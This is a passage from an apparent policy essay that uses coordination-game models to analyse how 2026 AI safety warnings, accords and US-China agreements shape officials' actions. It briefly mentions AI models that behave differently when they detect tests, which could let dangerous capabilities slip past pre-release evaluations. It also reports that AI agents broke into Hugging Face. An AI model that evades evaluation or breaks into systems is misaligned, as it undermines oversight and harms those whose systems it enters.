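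The letter's request covers the framework and not the test results, but publishing the framework alone could still help. If people knew which dangers the government looks for and when it would object, they could learn something when it lets a model through without comment.

Whether a message counts as public also depends on who the players are. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a channel between Washington and Beijing, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Legislators and companies would not receive an alert, so for them it would not be public. But if the two governments are the only players, a phone call between them is enough to give them common knowledge of its contents, and they could coordinate a response without alarming anyone else. An exchange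 of emails might not create common knowledge, as Rubinstein's example showed.

Even a televised statement may be less public than it looks. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, contrasts city squares and single-channel broadcasting, where people can tell that everyone else is watching, with personalised feeds, where they can't. The contrast applies better to voters than to officials, who meet and attend the same summits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, says in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that he didn't expect the Indian summit to produce treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally.

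### A long report and a one-page accord

The international report is more precise than the White House accord but probably less public, because it is more than 150 pages long, while the accord is one page that the president signed in front of the press.

The beauty-contest game shows how much this could matter. Suppose r, the weight on matching others, is 0.5, and everyone has private information with a precision of 1. One official in five also reads a report with a precision of 1, and everyone hears a leader's statement with a precision of 0.25.

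| One-unit change in the message | Average action moves by | If nobody cared about others |
|---|---|---|
| Report, read by a fifth | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Leader's statement, heard by all | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Report, read by all | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The leader's statement moves the group about three times as much as the report does. Most of this comes from its larger audience, since it would have twice the effect even if nobody cared what the others did. The rest comes from people knowing that the others heard it too.

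Scientists can gain more by getting officials to read their report together than by making it slightly more accurate. A press release reaches more people but is less precise. In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio calls the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". The full report describes what each safeguard can and can't do, but it gives few officials a message that simple to repeat.

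### Where a warning matters most

A public warning should have its largest effect on a group that is already close to acting. Suppose public and private information are equally precise, y initially equals θ, and a warning then raises y by 0.5. If θ is 0.5, support for the rules rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If θ is −0.5, support rises only from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent. If θ is 1.5, almost everyone backs the rules before the warning.

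This prediction is hard to test because nobody can observe how close officials are to acting. If a warning changes nothing, someone who believes the model can always reply that the officials were too far from acting. To rule out that explanation, researchers would have to ask officials in advance how many colleagues would need to support a rule before they backed it, and how many they expect to do so. If the model is right, a warning should have the most effect in legislatures where the two numbers are close.

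### Errors that everyone shares

People give public signals extra weight, which magnifies any error in them. Discussions of AI warnings usually focus on false alarms, but official statements could also share an error that makes AI look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues note that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. An institute, a developer and an international panel that all rely on such tests could make the same mistake.

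Suppose officials hear three statements, each with an error variance of 1, half from a shared blind spot and half from independent mistakes. The average of the three has a precision of 1.5, but officials who treat the statements as independent would think it is 3. With r at 0.5 and private information of precision 1, these officials should give the average a weight of 0.75 in equilibrium, but would give it 0.86. If the blind spot makes the danger look one unit smaller, their average action would be 0.86 units too low.

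Some dependence of this kind certainly exists, since the UK institute helps run the international report and the report cites the companies' own security analyses. But their evidence doesn't necessarily all share a blind spot, and an institute that runs different tests could reduce the problem.

A statement also loses precision as the situation changes. The February report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An official who relied on the report in September was using evidence at least nine months old. Because AI is changing so fast, she should give the report less weight each month, but she may not reduce it enough, since Cornand and Baeriswyl's participants gave a poor public signal far too much weight.

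### When official voices conflict

In the basic model, conflicting official statements don't lower the precision of public information. If one official source puts θ at 1 and an equally good one puts it at 0, people who know how good the sources are take the average, 0.5. If the sources' errors are independent, this average is twice as precise as either source alone.

Conflicting statements make public information less precise when people are unsure which sources are good. Suppose each of two sources is equally likely to be accurate, with an error of standard deviation 0.1, or poor, with a standard deviation of 1. If they give the same figure, the chance that each one is accurate rises from 50 to 83 per cent. If their figures differ by 1, it falls to 34 per cent. Officials would then go back to relying on their own judgement and expect their colleagues to do the same.

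Some statements that seem to conflict are about different things. Weeks after the international report appeared, the American delegation to the Indian summit rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The rejection showed other governments what the United States was likely to do. It didn't contradict the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

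A government's announcement about whether it will act can matter even if it changes nobody's view of the danger. Suppose governments play the investment game with small private errors, and one of them counts for 30 per cent of the total. If it announces that it will stay out, the cutoff for the others rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and if it commits to acting, the cutoff falls to 0.35. If θ is 0.6, the other governments would act before hearing the refusal but not after it.

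The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the alert system with China but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An official could conclude from this that the president took the danger seriously and still expect him to oppose her bill.

Two versions of one agreement can also leave people unsure what others think it contains. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this version and one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump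 that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version limits what armies may do, while Xinhua's states a general aim. The leaders know what they agreed, but an American general who has heard only Bessent's version can't be sure that his Chinese counterpart has heard of any limit.

### Wording that everyone can accept

A statement that many people have to approve tends to leave out whatever they disagree about. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range may honestly reflect what the experts know, but it excludes so little that an official can't learn much from it about the speed of progress.

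Agreement can also make a statement more precise, because the mistakes of many experts cancel out. If each expert's error has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the average of 100 experts' estimates has an error variance of 0.01. If half of each expert's variance comes from an error they all share, the variance of the average can't fall below 0.5, however many experts take part. Consensus wording therefore does most harm where the experts had precise but different views and replaced them with a vague one.

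The accord's wording is even vaguer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former government negotiator of security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the document has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

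The former negotiator's main complaint is that the accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged. In a coordination game, the accord, like a voluntary pause, could still work if it led each company to expect the others to comply. But it gives them little reason to expect this, because the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. Unless the companies publish those reports, none can tell whether its rivals complied. The promise to meet regularly may be the most useful part of the accord, because the companies could compare their practices at the meetings.

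### What followed, and why

The statements of 2026 were followed mostly by more statements, along with some new bodies and channels. On the day of the accord, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring also describe a "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, which was to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but no law had followed by the start of December.

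The United States and China went somewhat further. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had promised their dialogue would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. At the summit, they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

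This record doesn't contradict the models, but it gives them little support. The models allow for a weak response if the statements were vague, officials were far from acting, or officials weren't waiting for each other. Where governments did respond, there are at least three other possible explanations.

One explanation is that the statements, or the facts behind them, were new to the people who responded. Crowell & Moring links the June order to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. A president who learned of those risks in a private briefing might have signed the same order.

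Events are another explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An event like this gives people new information and shows them that everybody else has it. The break-in could therefore explain much of the activity in September even if official warnings had no effect, but it can't explain the June order, which came earlier.

Officials may also use a statement as political cover. Someone who already wants stricter rules can cite an international panel if voters or donors complain, and someone who opposes them can point out that the companies have signed an accord. Officials also have elections to consider. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thought a farm deal with China could help Trump at home after his party's losses in the midterm elections.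 An agreement on AI might also appeal to him for reasons unrelated to the risks of AI.

These explanations make different predictions about who has to hear a warning. If the warning changes an official's position by informing her, a private briefing should work as well as a broadcast. If it gives her cover, the people who will judge her, such as voters, have to hear it. If it helps her coordinate with her colleagues, they have to hear it, and she has to know that they did. A change of position after a closed session that all her colleagues attended is better evidence for coordination than a change after a televised speech.

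### A direct test

An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information by giving everyone the same AI warning and varying only what they know about who else has seen it. The researchers could tell one group of legislative staff that nobody else will receive the warning, and another group that all their colleagues have read it. Each person would then decide whether to sign a letter that the organisers will publish, with names, only if half the group signs.

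As a check, people could also be given a choice that doesn't depend on what other people do, such as whether to attend a course on AI risk. If the warning affects both choices more when it is public, people may just take a public warning more seriously. If coordination is the reason, making the warning public would mainly affect whether they sign the letter. Asking people how many colleagues they expect to sign would show whether their beliefs about others also changed.

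In the earlier example, the investment game predicts a difference of 14 percentage points between the two groups, but the real difference would probably be smaller. In Cornand and Heinemann's experiment with abstract numbers, publicity added only about a quarter to a third of the extra weight that theory predicts. At that rate, the difference would be around 4 points, and the researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A null result from a small experiment would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

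### When nothing happens

If no disaster follows a warning, everyone can see this, so the quiet is a public signal too. How much people should learn from it depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose officials put the probability that AI is seriously dangerous at 50 per cent. If a serious danger had a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster within a year, a quiet year would lower their estimate to 44 per cent. If that chance were 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to 9 per cent.

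Officials should learn even less from a year without a disaster if the warning led people to take precautions. If the precautions cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 20 to 5 per cent, the estimated probability that the warning was right is still 49 per cent after such a year. But officials who don't account for the precautions will think the warning was wrong, and those who do may still expect their colleagues to think it was wrong.

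Ova studies an extreme case, the predicted collapse of capitalism. He counts at least fifteen crises since 1848 that people wrongly announced as the final one. If each had the same independent chance of ending the system, this record would be compatible with a chance as high as 18 per cent per crisis. Ova also argues that every crisis led to reforms that made the next one less dangerous, and he concedes that he selected the fifteen cases himself. The comparison with AI is loose, since banks have had many panics to learn from, but the same arithmetic applies, so a few false alarms are weak evidence that a danger is small.

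### Warning early or holding back

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The models add a reason to speak early. If many officials privately think the case for rules is strong but doubt that their colleagues agree, waiting for better evidence wouldn't remove those doubts, but a prominent warning can help even if it contains nothing new.

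In Morris and Shin's game, a public announcement does harm only if it is much less precise than what people already know. Most officials know little about frontier AI, so even a vague warning might improve their decisions, which is a reason to speak to them early. Developers know far more, and the same warning might make their decisions worse by drawing them away from their own test results, especially if they care a lot about staying close to their rivals.

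The best argument for restraint is that a speaker can lose credibility. Suppose officials think an institute is equally likely to be a good judge, whose warnings come true 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, whose warnings come true 30 per cent of the time. They give its first warning a 60 per cent chance of coming true. If that warning fails, they lower the chance that the institute is a good judge to 12.5 per cent, and give a second warning a 37.5 per cent chance of coming true. If they act only on warnings they think are more likely than not to come true, they ignore the second one. Each official also knows that her colleagues saw the first warning fail, so even one who still trusts the institute may not expect enough of them to act with her.

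An institute can avoid some of this damage without staying silent. If it warns of a one-in-five chance of disaster over a stated period, it loses little credibility when the period ends quietly, whereas a warning that "disaster is coming" would look wrong. Publishing on a fixed schedule also helps, because people then don't wonder why the institute chose to speak that day. However, a modest probability makes a dull headline, so fewer people will hear it or expect others to have heard it. An institute that wants to influence a group of officials could make up for this by presenting its estimate to all of them in the same room.
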